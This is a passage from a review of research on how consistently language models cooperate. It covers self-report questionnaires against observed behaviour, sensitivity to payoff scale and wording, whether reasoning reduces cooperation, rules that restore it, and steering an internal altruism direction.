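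Contreras ran a factor analysis on the first 15 runs of the 240 statements, weighting the runs so that each model counted once. Parallel analysis suggested 19 factors, but he judged most of these to be small by-products of the method. He compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose five because they were the easiest to interpret and reproduce. A hundred statements clearly belonged to one of the five. Cronbach's alpha was between 0.930 and 0.974, and the other 15 runs produced nearly the same loadings (a congruence of at least 0.957, where 1 is a perfect match).

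These figures show that each model describes itself consistently. They are weaker evidence that the five factors would appear in other models, because both halves of the data came from the same 25 models. A stricter check of the factor structure gave a fit index of 0.646, below the 0.90 or more that researchers usually want. When Contreras left out OpenAI's four models, the congruence of the verbosity factor fell to 0.61.

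To compare the models' words with their behaviour, he gave each model 20 everyday requests and collected five answers to each request, 2,500 in all. A group of 151 people rated 300 of the answers on the five factors, and three AI judges rated all 2,500.

| Factor | What a high scorer claims | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and AI judges | People's ratings and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
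| Responsiveness | Adapts to users and engages with them | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | Stays within the request, withholds judgement | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | Refuses doubtful requests | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | Is original, confident and opinionated | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | Adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |

None of the factors is cooperation. Responsiveness is the closest, since it involves adjusting to a partner, while deference is more like obedience. Neither involves giving something up so that someone else does better. The study is therefore evidence about self-reports in general, and only indirectly about cooperation.

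Models' self-reports correlated with people's ratings of them at only 0.09 on average, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18. Noise in the ratings is not enough to explain this, because Contreras estimated their reliability and calculated that a perfect self-report could have reached a correlation between 0.55 and 0.78, depending on the factor. The failure is clearest for guardedness, because people and AI judges agreed most about the models on that trait. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

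Only verbosity had a sizeable correlation, and that could be due to chance (the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.70). Models that called themselves wordy hardly wrote more words than others, with a correlation of 0.12.

The two kinds of questionnaire item didn't agree with each other either. When Contreras scored the same intended traits from the rated statements and from the four-option scenarios, the correlation between the two sets of scores averaged −0.07. So even among self-reports, which models look most deferential or warm depends on the question format.

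Models' self-reports of responsiveness agreed much better with AI judges' ratings (0.53) than with people's ratings of the same models (0.18). The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04) and would not remain so after correcting for the number of factors tested. If it is real, models and AI judges may use similar standards for what a helpful assistant sounds like, and a cooperation questionnaire that passes a check against AI judges could still fail one against people.

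### Broad traits and specific intentions

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, reached a similar conclusion using questionnaires designed for people. They measured the five standard personality traits and self-regulation in 12 models, then tested the models on risk-taking, stereotyping, honesty and sycophancy (giving in to a user's opinion). Only about 24 per cent of the links between a trait and a task were significant. Of those, 52 per cent ran in the direction that research on people would predict, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Links with agreeableness, the trait closest to cooperativeness, ran in the expected direction most often, but their 62 per cent was still within the range of chance.

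Andric and Contreras compared models with one another, while Han and colleagues analysed each model separately, across 27 combinations of prompt, temperature and repetition. Han and colleagues therefore mostly tested whether a model behaves more agreeably in the settings where it describes itself as more agreeable. They also found that post-training (the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant) makes self-descriptions much more stable. If a model's self-description hardly changes between settings, there is little variation to relate to its behaviour. Their results therefore don't rule out that models that describe themselves as more agreeable also behave more agreeably than other models.

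The same group has since argued that broad traits were the wrong thing to measure. In people, such traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, while a stated intention to do it correlates at about 0.47. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about specific intentions, such as whether they meant to turn over cards carefully in the card game that measured risk-taking.

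When models answered the questions and did the task in the same conversation, their intentions and related attitudes correlated with their behaviour at 0.40 on average across risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy. For broad traits, the correlation was no higher than 0.07. In a fourth task, on implicit bias, the correlation was negative, as it sometimes is in people who are trying to suppress a bias.

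Much of this agreement disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.07. Across all tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B still behaved in line with their answers.

The questions themselves seem to have changed the behaviour. They came in opposed versions, such as one favouring caution and another favouring risk, and models tended to adopt whichever policy they had just read. A model's sycophancy in one conversation didn't even predict its sycophancy in the other (−0.02). Testers who want to predict behaviour therefore need to give the questionnaire in a separate conversation, as Kocielnik and colleagues recommend.

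### Judging other people's cooperation

A model might reveal its attitude to cooperation through what it approves of in others. Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025), in *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of a donor who either gives something up to help a recipient or refuses to help. The prompt specified whether the model already considered the recipient good or bad, and the model then had to call the donor good or bad.

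The models agreed almost completely that helping a good recipient was good and refusing one was bad. Only Llama 2 7B clearly differed. Most models also approved of helping a bad recipient, but they disagreed about refusing one. Some condemned the refusal, some excused it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no clear rule. Llama 3.3 70B came close to a stricter norm, approving of donors who refused a bad recipient and disapproving of those who helped one.

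Pires and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 agents who repeatedly decide whether to help one another, copy the most successful strategies, and judge each other by a fixed norm. Under all four norms below, agents approve of helping those judged good and disapprove of refusing to help them.

| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
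| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Image scoring, the norm that approves of every act of helping and condemns every refusal, produced much less cooperation than stern judging, even though it might look like the most cooperative attitude. Most of the models fell between image scoring and simple standing. When the researchers told several models that their goal was to maximise cooperation, all of them moved towards image scoring.

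The simulated ranking depends on all agents sharing the same opinion of each agent. When agents formed their own opinions, cooperation fell almost to zero under Llama 3.3 70B's norm but held up fairly well under Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which is close to image scoring.

Approval is awkward to use in a test. Nearly all the models give the same answer to questions about helping good people, so those questions can't tell the models apart. Their answers differ on questions about people with a bad reputation, but no single answer to those is the cooperative one in all circumstances.

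It is also unclear whether models follow the norms they endorse, since these models judged donors and didn't play the game themselves. Llama 3.3 70B may not follow its own strict norm, because it seemed slightly more willing to cooperate after a defection in Affonso's games. But that pattern may be an artifact, and one defection is not the same as a bad reputation, so the comparison is inconclusive.

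### Why words and choices might come apart

Training may teach models to give approved answers about themselves. Developers reward text that people like, and this presumably includes descriptions of the model's own character. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, had 22 models rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as cruel and kind. They argue that the same training shapes both the ratings and the models' behaviour, so the ratings are not a neutral measure of that behaviour. Consistent with this, models in Han and colleagues' study scored higher on agreeableness after post-training than before it, and all but one of Andric's models rated their altruism above the middle of the scale.

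But self-flattering answers would lower the correlations only if they raised some models' self-reports more than others, or left little variation between models. On Contreras's deference scale, every model averaged below 2 out of 5, which shows how closely the answers can cluster. A questionnaire on cooperation would need items without an obviously admirable answer. Test designers often reverse the wording of half the items to detect a habit of agreeing with everything, but this won't detect a model that always picks the nicer answer, because it can do so however the item is worded.

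Another explanation is that most questionnaire items describe no real choice. A model that endorses helping others hasn't been told what it would give up by helping, who would benefit, or whether the partner has just betrayed it. In a game, these details can decide the outcome. Kocielnik and colleagues' results partly support this explanation, because specific questions predicted behaviour better than general ones. However, Contreras's items also described fairly concrete behaviour, and they still predicted very little. Making items specific enough may also defeat their purpose, because an item that states the payoffs, the partner's last move and the number of rounds left is practically a game already, and the tester could simply record the model's choice.

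The forced choices are hypothetical too, and researchers disagree about whether such choices count as behaviour. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compares the principles models state in answer to general questions with their decisions in concrete scenarios, and treats those decisions as revealed preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) treats a choice without consequences as only a stated preference. In that study, 20 models had to carry out the tasks they chose. Choices in Andric's scenarios would count as behaviour by the first definition but not the second, because neither the model nor anyone else actually loses $100.

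His scenarios also ask the model to advise a friend, so advice to keep the money may serve the friend's interests. Telling the friend to swim out to a drowning stranger scores as altruistic, even though it could get the friend killed. In a pilot that included a balanced option, every model chose it every time. The final version omits that option, so it records which of two extremes a model picks when it can't give the answer it would otherwise choose.

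If the choices are themselves a kind of statement, their correlation with self-reports, weak or strong, doesn't show whether the self-reports are right. A model's explanation of its own choice calls for the same caution. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) compares two kinds of evidence: the reasons models give for cooperating, and how their choices change when, for instance, their actions become public. It recommends using both, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its choices, and companies often don't release the full reasoning.

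Hypothetical choices can't be the whole explanation, though. Contreras's study measured how models actually answered ordinary requests, including whether their answers were long-winded or overcautious, and self-reports still failed to predict this behaviour for four of the five factors. Before using questionnaire items in a test of cooperativeness, researchers would need to show that the items predict which models give something up for a partner in a separate conversation. Until then, questionnaire scores are best left out of the total.

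## Does the same model stay cooperative when the conditions change?

A tester can run only a few versions of a game, so the score is useful if the model would act much the same, or at least predictably, in the versions left out. A cooperative player has no reason to act differently when the tester relabels the two options, renames the currency or rephrases an instruction. It does have a reason when the tester changes whether the players will meet again, the reward for betrayal, or whether someone can penalise a defector. A model that cooperates less because the options are now called J and F is unreliable, but cooperating less because the game is about to end may be a sensible response.

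### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

In game theory, multiplying all payoffs by the same positive constant only changes the units, like quoting prices in cents. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether it changes how models play. In their basic prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs are penalties that players try to keep low. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets 10. The researchers multiplied these numbers by each of ten constants between 0.01 and 1,000. Five models each played ten-round games against themselves in five languages. Across the languages, each model had 200 pairs of players at each scale, for a total of 10,000 pairs, or 12,000 with a sixth model in the appendix.

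| Model | Cooperation at ×0.01 (%) | At ×1 (%) | At ×1,000 (%) | Gap between highest and lowest of ten scales (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7 | 45.2 | 40.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8 | 57.6 | 65.3 | 24.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2 | 77.4 | 68.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6 | 41.6 | 41.1 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4 | 80.9 | 86.5 | 63.6 |

All five gaps were larger than chance would produce. Grok was the least cooperative model at the smallest scale and the most cooperative at the largest. The rank correlation between those two scales was −0.10.

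The differences between models are much steadier if we leave out the two smallest scales, at which no penalty exceeds 1. At each of the other eight, Grok, Gemini and GPT all cooperated more than Claude and Qwen. Based on the published averages, steady differences between models account for about 66 per cent of the variation across all ten scales, and about 90 per cent without the two smallest. So a tester who avoids those two scales would get roughly the same ranking most of the time. The cooperation rates themselves would still be unreliable, since Grok's fell from 88 per cent at ×10 to 65 per cent at ×100 and rose again to 87 per cent at ×1,000.

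The prompt told every agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish, and these percentages average the two, so they aren't the models' default rates. The change of scale might also give a model some reason to play differently, because the penalties stand for years in prison. Mutual cooperation sends each player to prison for about a week at the smallest scale and 2,000 years at the largest. But that hardly explains why Grok cooperated far more as the penalties grew while Gemini cooperated less.

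Huynh and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that fractional payoffs are rare in training text and that the rest of the prompt stays the same when the numbers change. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. An earlier version of the paper tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. All three cooperated more at ordinary or high stakes than at low ones, and the researchers took this as a sign of alignment training. The five newer models don't all change in the same direction as the stakes rise.

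### Language and wording

The effect of scale also depended on the language of the prompt. For every model, the gap in cooperation between the highest and lowest scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others, and for Grok in English it reached 85.5 points. The language that produced the most cooperation also differed from model to model, so changing the language can change how the models rank.

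Some of the differences between languages may come from a mistake in the prompts. The Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but then tell the player to maximise its reward. Huynh and colleagues kept the error so that their prompts would match those of an earlier project, and they warn against attributing the differences to language or culture. In translated tests, the effect of one odd sentence can easily be mistaken for a cultural difference.

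Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) studied wording within a single language in *Benevolent Dictators?*. They wrote ten neutral versions of the dictator game's instructions and gave each to eight models ten times. They then varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, one at a time. The most common result was an equal split. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 stayed close to it, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and, to some extent, Mixtral were erratic. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", though the two mean the same thing.

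The steadiness of Claude and DeepSeek shows little about how they differ from other models, because an equal split is an obvious answer and most of the models usually gave it. The plots also pool all ten wordings, which makes it hard to separate the effect of wording from chance variation in repeated answers. And each model converted its own free-text answers into numbers, so some of Gemini's apparent inconsistency could come from errors in that conversion.

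System prompts matter more in practice. A plain "You are a helpful assistant" changed little compared with no system prompt. But long prompts of the kind used in the DeepSeek and Grok products made several models markedly more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 Mini. Claude's prompt had little effect on any of the models. So when a company adds its own long instructions, the model it sells may share differently than it did in testing.

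### Length, temptation and one added sentence

Changes to the length of a game are different, because a sensible player should respond to them. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, examined this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1. For this part, they asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round, and 50 times what it would do after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, rather than having it play whole games. The answers give a complete strategy for a player that remembers only one round.

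In the basic version, all five models cooperated after mutual cooperation. Four always cooperated in the first round, and the fifth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 41 times out of 50. The models differed in how they responded after a round in which at least one player defected. GPT-4o always defected after such a round. Claude Sonnet 4 defected only if it had cooperated and its partner had defected. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 13 times out of 50 even then.

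Pal and colleagues then told the models that the game would end after each round with probability w, so a game lasts 1/w rounds on average. Suppose the partner cooperates until the other player defects, then defects in every later round. Against this partner, a player who always cooperates earns an average of 3/w points, while one who always defects earns 5 + (1/w − 1). When w is 0.01, cooperating earns 300 points and defecting earns 104. When w is 0.5, both earn 6, so even the harshest threat of retaliation only makes cooperating as good as defecting. Cooperation should therefore become less common as w rises.

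Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative in some situations. Claude and Llama didn't react to w, the probability that the game continues for another round. How vulnerable this makes Claude depends on the length of the game. Against a partner who always defects, Claude would cooperate every other round, so the partner would alternate between earning 5 points and 1 point. In a game of about 100 rounds, that partner would total about 301 points on average, compared with 300 if both players always cooperated. In a game of about two rounds, the partner would average 7.3 points, compared with 6. Claude's rule is therefore nearly safe from exploitation in long games, but not in short ones.

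The models adapted better to changes in temptation. In another set of experiments, each player got 10 for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection, while a player who betrayed a cooperator got 10 + x, so a larger x made defection more attractive. As x rose, GPT-5 moved from a forgiving rule to almost constant defection, and GPT-4o and Gemini became less forgiving. Claude again kept the same rule until x reached 10, when mutual defection gave both players as much as mutual cooperation.

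In games of exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated until the last round and then defected. The other four models cooperated in every round of every game.

One of these models, Llama 3.3 70B, looks like one of the most cooperative or one of the least, depending on the study. In Affonso's games, it rarely cooperated even with partners who had just cooperated, so the more hostile opponents in those games can't explain the result. Affonso pooled different games and used a higher temperature, which might explain part of it.

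Adding a single sentence to the prompt can have an effect of similar size. Pal and colleagues tested nine such sentences. "Exploit the other agent as much as possible" made all five models defect almost constantly, as expected of models that follow instructions. "Maximize your own number of points" did the same to Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini. This is more surprising, because the basic prompt already stated that the final reward was the total number of points, so the extra sentence hardly changed the goal. Constant defection is also a poor way to collect points in a long game, as the comparison of 300 with 104 shows. These models seem to have reacted more to the sentence's competitive tone than to its content. Llama, by contrast, retaliated but still cooperated with cooperators, and GPT-5 kept a partly cooperative rule.

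This makes studies harder to compare, because many researchers include some version of that sentence in their prompts and others leave it out.

### Playing against oneself

A model might also have good reason to treat some partners differently. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, both players received 10 points, and every point contributed to a common pool returned 0.8 points to each player. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent as another AI agent. In the other, it falsely described the opponent as the model itself. GPT-4o's prompt, for example, named GPT-4o as the opponent.

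A player loses 0.2 points for each point it contributes, but gains 0.6 if a copy of itself contributes the same amount. So a selfish model should contribute more when it believes it is playing a copy, while a model that cares only about the total points should contribute everything in both conditions.

Long and Teplica also varied the instructions, telling the models to prioritise the common good, telling them to prioritise their own payoff, or giving them only the rules. They ran 100 games for each combination. They then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts that didn't ask for reasons or remind the models each round who the opponent was. The table shows how much the average contribution across the four models changed when the prompt told each model that it was playing against itself.

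| Instruction to both players | Original prompts (points out of 10) | Reworded prompts (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the common good | −2.8 to −0.4 | −0.5 to 0.4 |
| Rules only | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.4 to 0.3 |
| Prioritise own payoff | 2.0 to 3.3 | −0.6 to 0.5 |

With the original prompts, the selfish players behaved as the argument about copies predicts, but the players meant to care about the common good did the opposite of what one would hope. Long and Teplica speculate that these models became wary of an opponent as capable as themselves.

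The researchers conclude that the effect survived the rewording in a weaker form. That seems generous, because under selfish instructions Llama 4 and Qwen3 went from contributing 2 to 3 points more when told they were playing themselves to contributing about half a point less. When four copies of one model actually played one another, Claude Sonnet 4 under the collective instruction contributed up to 2.5 points more when told so, although it had contributed less in the two-player games. Telling a model that it faces itself can clearly change how much it contributes, but these experiments don't show a consistent attitude to copies. The researchers also changed the wording, the reminders and the request for reasons together between the two versions, so it's unclear which made the difference.

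### Does reasoning make models selfish?

Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Several researchers have worried that this makes them less cooperative, because a player who works through a one-off social dilemma will find that defecting earns a higher payoff. The best-known evidence is *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025), which Long and Teplica summarise. Seven models played 15 rounds of a public goods game, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 series often defected, while the others largely cooperated.

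*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the difference had disappeared in more recent models, because nearly all of them now defected. The models played single rounds of four games: a prisoner's dilemma, a trust game, a public goods game and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. Each player does better by undercutting the other by a dollar, and if both follow this reasoning, they end up at $2.

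In most cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 30B and Gemini 3 Flash defected 100 per cent of the time, and Gemini did so with its reasoning switched on or off. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, but it still free-rode in about 80 per cent of public goods games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train all their models on text produced by reasoning models, so a model can learn the conclusion without doing the reasoning.

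The comparison with and without reasoning provides only limited evidence. Qwen3 30B isn't a reasoning model, but the prompt asked it to think step by step. Only Gemini without reasoning answered directly, and it already defected almost always, so reasoning could hardly have made it less cooperative.

Kumar and colleagues reportedly tested 41 models that anyone can download and found no credible difference in cooperation for reasoning variants, meaning that the plausible range for the effect included zero. Several differences between the studies might explain why this result doesn't match the earlier ones.

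The choice of games probably matters most. Reasoning should reduce cooperation where a player does better by defecting, as in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. In Kumar and colleagues' weakest-link and O-Ring games, the selfish choice is less clear. Reasoning could raise cooperation in such games, lower it in others and have little effect overall.

The instructions may matter nearly as much. Tewolde and colleagues told every model to maximise its own total points, so the models that defected in a single round may simply have been following instructions. Pal and colleagues' results suggest that such an instruction could turn a mostly cooperative model into a defector. The 41 models were also fairly small, with at most 70 billion parameters, and small models may not reliably reason their way to the selfish answer. Finally, failing to find a credible effect doesn't show that there is none, especially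 if the sample included only a few reasoning models.

A decisive experiment would test one model with its reasoning switched on and off, in one-off and repeated games, and with and without the instruction to maximise its own points, but none of these studies covers all of these conditions.

### Rules that bring cooperation back

The main purpose of *CoopEval* was to find out whether different rules would lead the same self-interested models to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues tried four kinds:

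- Repetition: the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players change partners every round but see what the new partner did before, and in one version also what that partner's earlier partners did.
- Mediation: players can hand their decision to a mediator that acts according to who else has done so.
- Contracts: players agree in advance on payments that depend on their actions.

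The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The researchers proved that full cooperation can be an equilibrium under each kind of rule, even among purely selfish players, if repeated encounters are likely enough and players know enough about the past.

The next table shows average payoffs, scaled so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The reputation column uses the simpler version.

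| Model | One round, no rule | Repetition | Reputation | Mediation | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.87 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
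| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

On average, contracts recovered 80 per cent of the group's possible gain and mediation recovered 70 per cent. For every model, repetition worked moderately well and reputation worked poorly. Mediation helped the newer large models most. GPT-4o often failed to hand over its decision to the mediator, even when it had identified that as the best choice in its reasoning.

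The figures for single models measure how much each one earned, not how much it cooperated. GPT-4o scored below zero without any rule because it sometimes cooperated and the others exploited it. Gemini scored above 1 with contracts, more than it could have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude did badly partly because it was, in the researchers' words, sometimes "overly nice". A tester who treated these payoffs as cooperation scores would rank some models below others that cooperated less.

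When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which successful models become more common and unsuccessful ones die out, cooperation rose to between 90 and 100 per cent. It rose because the mixture of models changed, while each model behaved as before. The result is therefore some evidence about markets but little evidence about how stable any one model is.

The repetition results look inconsistent with those of Pal and colleagues, whose Claude and Gemini models turned to defection in a repeated game when told to maximise their own points. Most of Tewolde and colleagues' models had the same goal, yet cooperated quite often. These models were newer, and all except Gemini without reasoning could think before answering, whereas Pal and colleagues allowed only a single-letter answer. Perhaps reasoning leads a self-interested model to defect in one-off games and cooperate in repeated ones.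 But Gemini did about as well under repetition without reasoning as with it, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

The models didn't always respond sensibly to the rules. Under the reputation rule, they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, although a good reputation is worth less in a short game. Under repetition, the probability of another round made little difference.

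### What should count as a stable disposition?

Psychologists have argued about a similar question in people since the 1960s. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel pointed out that measures of the same trait in different situations seldom correlated above about 0.30. A child who cheated on a test wouldn't necessarily lie at home. Some psychologists concluded that situations, rather than traits, explain most of what people do. Defenders of traits, notably Seymour Epstein, replied that a single act is a poor measure of a trait. When researchers average a person's behaviour over many occasions, the differences between people become much more consistent. Others pointed out that famous effects of situations, expressed as correlations, were often not much larger than 0.30 or 0.40.

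Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that a person may respond consistently to each kind of situation, even if their behaviour varies from one situation to another. In their example of aggression among children, one child lashes out when other children tease him, and another when adults scold her. Both might be equally aggressive on average, and each might look inconsistent to someone who compares the two situations. But if a child shows the same pattern week after week, that pattern is a stable characteristic of the child, which psychologists call an if–then profile.

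A simple equation separates these ideas. Write the cooperation of model i in situation s as

yᵢₛ = μ + αᵢ + βₛ + γᵢₛ + εᵢₛ,

where μ is the overall average, αᵢ is how much more or less the model cooperates in general, βₛ is the effect of the situation on all models, γᵢₛ is the model's own way of responding to that situation, and εᵢₛ is chance. The traditional idea of a trait concerns α. Critics of traits emphasised β. An if–then profile is a set of γ values that stays the same when the tester repeats the experiment. Repetition is what distinguishes γ from ε, and it is much cheaper with models than with children.

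In the payoff-scaling study, α accounts for 66 per cent of the variation in average cooperation rates, as noted earlier. The common effect of scale, β, accounts for about 8 per cent, and the remaining 26 per cent is mostly γ. This is fairly good evidence that each model has a stable general level of cooperation, at least within one game. But the rates are averaged over five languages and two opposite personas, which hides some of the variation, and a test in one language with one prompt would be less consistent.

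The same data show why a stable if–then profile isn't enough to establish a cooperative disposition. Grok mostly defects when the payoffs are tiny fractions and mostly cooperates otherwise. If that pattern recurred in every repetition, the profile would be perfectly stable. But it would be odd to call it part of a disposition to cooperate, because the size of the unit has nothing to do with the partner's welfare or with what Grok gives up by cooperating. To count as a cooperative disposition, a profile has to depend on conditions that a cooperative agent would have reason to care about.

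Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost the same answers however soon the game was likely to end and however tempting defection became, so a tester who looked only for unchanging scores would rate it as more stable than GPT-5. But GPT-5's answers mostly shifted with the incentives, so knowing the incentives would help predict them. Claude's steadiness is desirable in an agent that should keep cooperating under temptation, but less so in one that has to deal with strangers once. Claude's answers did change for a poor reason, when it was told to pursue the goal it already had.

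By this standard, the models handle relevant changes better than irrelevant ones. GPT-5 responded sensibly to both the length of the game and the size of the temptation, and most of the models in *CoopEval* cooperated much more once the rules made it worthwhile. But fractional payoffs, a different abbreviation for the same currency and a redundant instruction all changed some models' behaviour, often by a lot and in different directions. Not every model was this sensitive, since Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by only 8 points over a hundred-thousandfold change in payoffs. Still, these results mean that a score from one wording at one payoff scale can't establish a model's general level of cooperation.

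A model's response to incentives might still be a more stable trait than its cooperation rate. To find out, researchers would need to test whether a model that responds sensibly to repetition or temptation in one game also does so in another. Pal and colleagues studied only the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues used four games but mainly compared payoffs.

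## When one cooperative behaviour is changed on purpose, do the others follow?

If models that cooperate in one game also give more in another, the cause may be a cooperative trait, or it may be general ability, the company that trained them or a shared test format. A researcher can rule out much of the latter by changing something inside a single model or in its instructions, and measuring several behaviours before and after. The model's maker, size and training stay the same, so they can't explain why two behaviours change together.

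The one-factor model predicts that raising the trait should move each score in proportion to that test's loading. If giving has a loading of 0.8 and trusting 0.5, raising the trait by one standard deviation should raise giving by 0.8 standard deviations and trusting by 0.5. If giving rises and trusting doesn't move at all, a single trait can't determine both scores, provided that the intervention acted on the trait itself.

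A model could learn by rote to answer "50" in dictator games, which would raise its giving without changing any underlying trait. An instruction to be kind to everyone, on the other hand, applies to every game, so it might raise all the scores even if the model's cooperative behaviours were unrelated habits. The most informative experiment therefore bases its intervention on one behaviour alone and then tests whether others change.

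### A direction inside one model

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. The researchers asked the model to divide $100 with an anonymous player and changed one word of the prompt. When the prompt called the model "a generous decision maker", it gave away 49.1 per cent on average, and when the prompt called it "a selfish decision maker", it gave 22.1 per cent. With neither word, it gave 46.4 per cent.

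The researchers then looked for the difference between these conditions in the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers in which many signals overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Because so few are active at once, researchers can often work out what each one represents.

The autoencoders for this model have over eight million features. Zhang and colleagues compared nine pairs of generous and selfish prompts, which varied in wording and amount of money. They kept only the features that differed in the same direction in every pair, then chose the 2,048 most strongly associated with the contrast.

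A feature can differ between two personas without affecting the choice, so the researchers also tested what happened when they changed features directly. While the model processed the generous prompt, they overwrote selected features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Overwriting 328 features that are relatively active in multi-step reasoning tasks cut giving by 10.3 points, more than a third of the gap between the two personas. Overwriting 327 features that are more active in quicker judgements, such as whether a film review is positive, cut it by only 1.0 point. Overwriting a similar number of the remaining candidate features changed it by 0.6 points.

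Zhang and colleagues then combined these 655 features into a steering vector f, which points from the selfish pattern of activity towards the generous one. They added αf to the model's activity in each layer they intervened on, so a positive α pushes the model in the generous direction and a negative α in the selfish one. The prompt no longer assigned any character.

The vector taken from the dictator game also changed the model's behaviour in the other games tested. With α at 1, the model offered more in an ultimatum game, contributed more to a public good and invested more in a trust game, and with α at −1 it did less of each. In the trust game, it invested 16.4 per cent of the money without the vector, 43.2 per cent with α at 1 and 2.8 per cent with α at −1. The vector had this effect even though the model's usual levels in the two games were far apart, since without the vector it gave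 away nearly half its money in the dictator game.

This is fairly strong evidence that a single internal cause can drive several prosocial behaviours, at least in one small model. But all the games lasted only one round, and none was a prisoner's dilemma.

### Generosity, equality or larger numbers?

It is less clear that the cause is altruism. Steering the model toward generosity also raised the smallest offer it would accept as a responder. An altruist has no obvious reason to demand more from a partner, but a player who prefers equal splits would offer more and demand more. The same pattern appeared across Araujo and Uhlig's six models.

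In one variant of the dictator game, the recipient received only 25 cents for each dollar the model gave up. Giving $40 would leave the pair with $70 instead of $100, so a player who wanted the pair to have as much as possible would keep everything. Steering raised giving here too, which isn't cooperation if cooperation means accepting a cost so that the group does better.

Alternatively, the vector may mostly change the size of the number the model writes. Every answer in these games was a whole number, and the generous or fair answer was always a larger one. Zhang and colleagues labelled each feature by the words it makes more likely, counting "zero", "low" and "small" as signs of self-interest and "50", "half" and "middle" as signs of fairness. They would therefore label a feature as selfish even if it only made small numbers more likely.

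The researchers checked for this with three trick questions that have numerical answers, such as how long a patch of lily pads takes to cover half a lake. Steering barely changed the answers. But each question has only one correct answer, which moderate steering may not change, whereas there are many reasonable ways to divide $100. A better control would be a task where the model can reasonably choose many different numbers and its choice affects nobody else. Zhang and colleagues ran two such tasks, one about waiting for money and one about a risky investment, but they present the results only as plots and don't discuss them. A common-pool game would also help, because cooperating in that game means taking a smaller amount.

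Even if the vector does track concern for others, the experiment shows only that a shared cause can change these behaviours, not that the same cause explains why some models normally cooperate more than others. Similarly, alcohol makes many people both more talkative and clumsier, but among sober people, the talkative ones may be no clumsier than the rest.

### A vector taken from currency trading

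Control vectors work similarly but don't need an autoencoder. A researcher runs a model on pairs of prompts that differ in only a few words, takes the difference in its internal activity, and adds a multiple of that difference to the model's activity while it answers another prompt.

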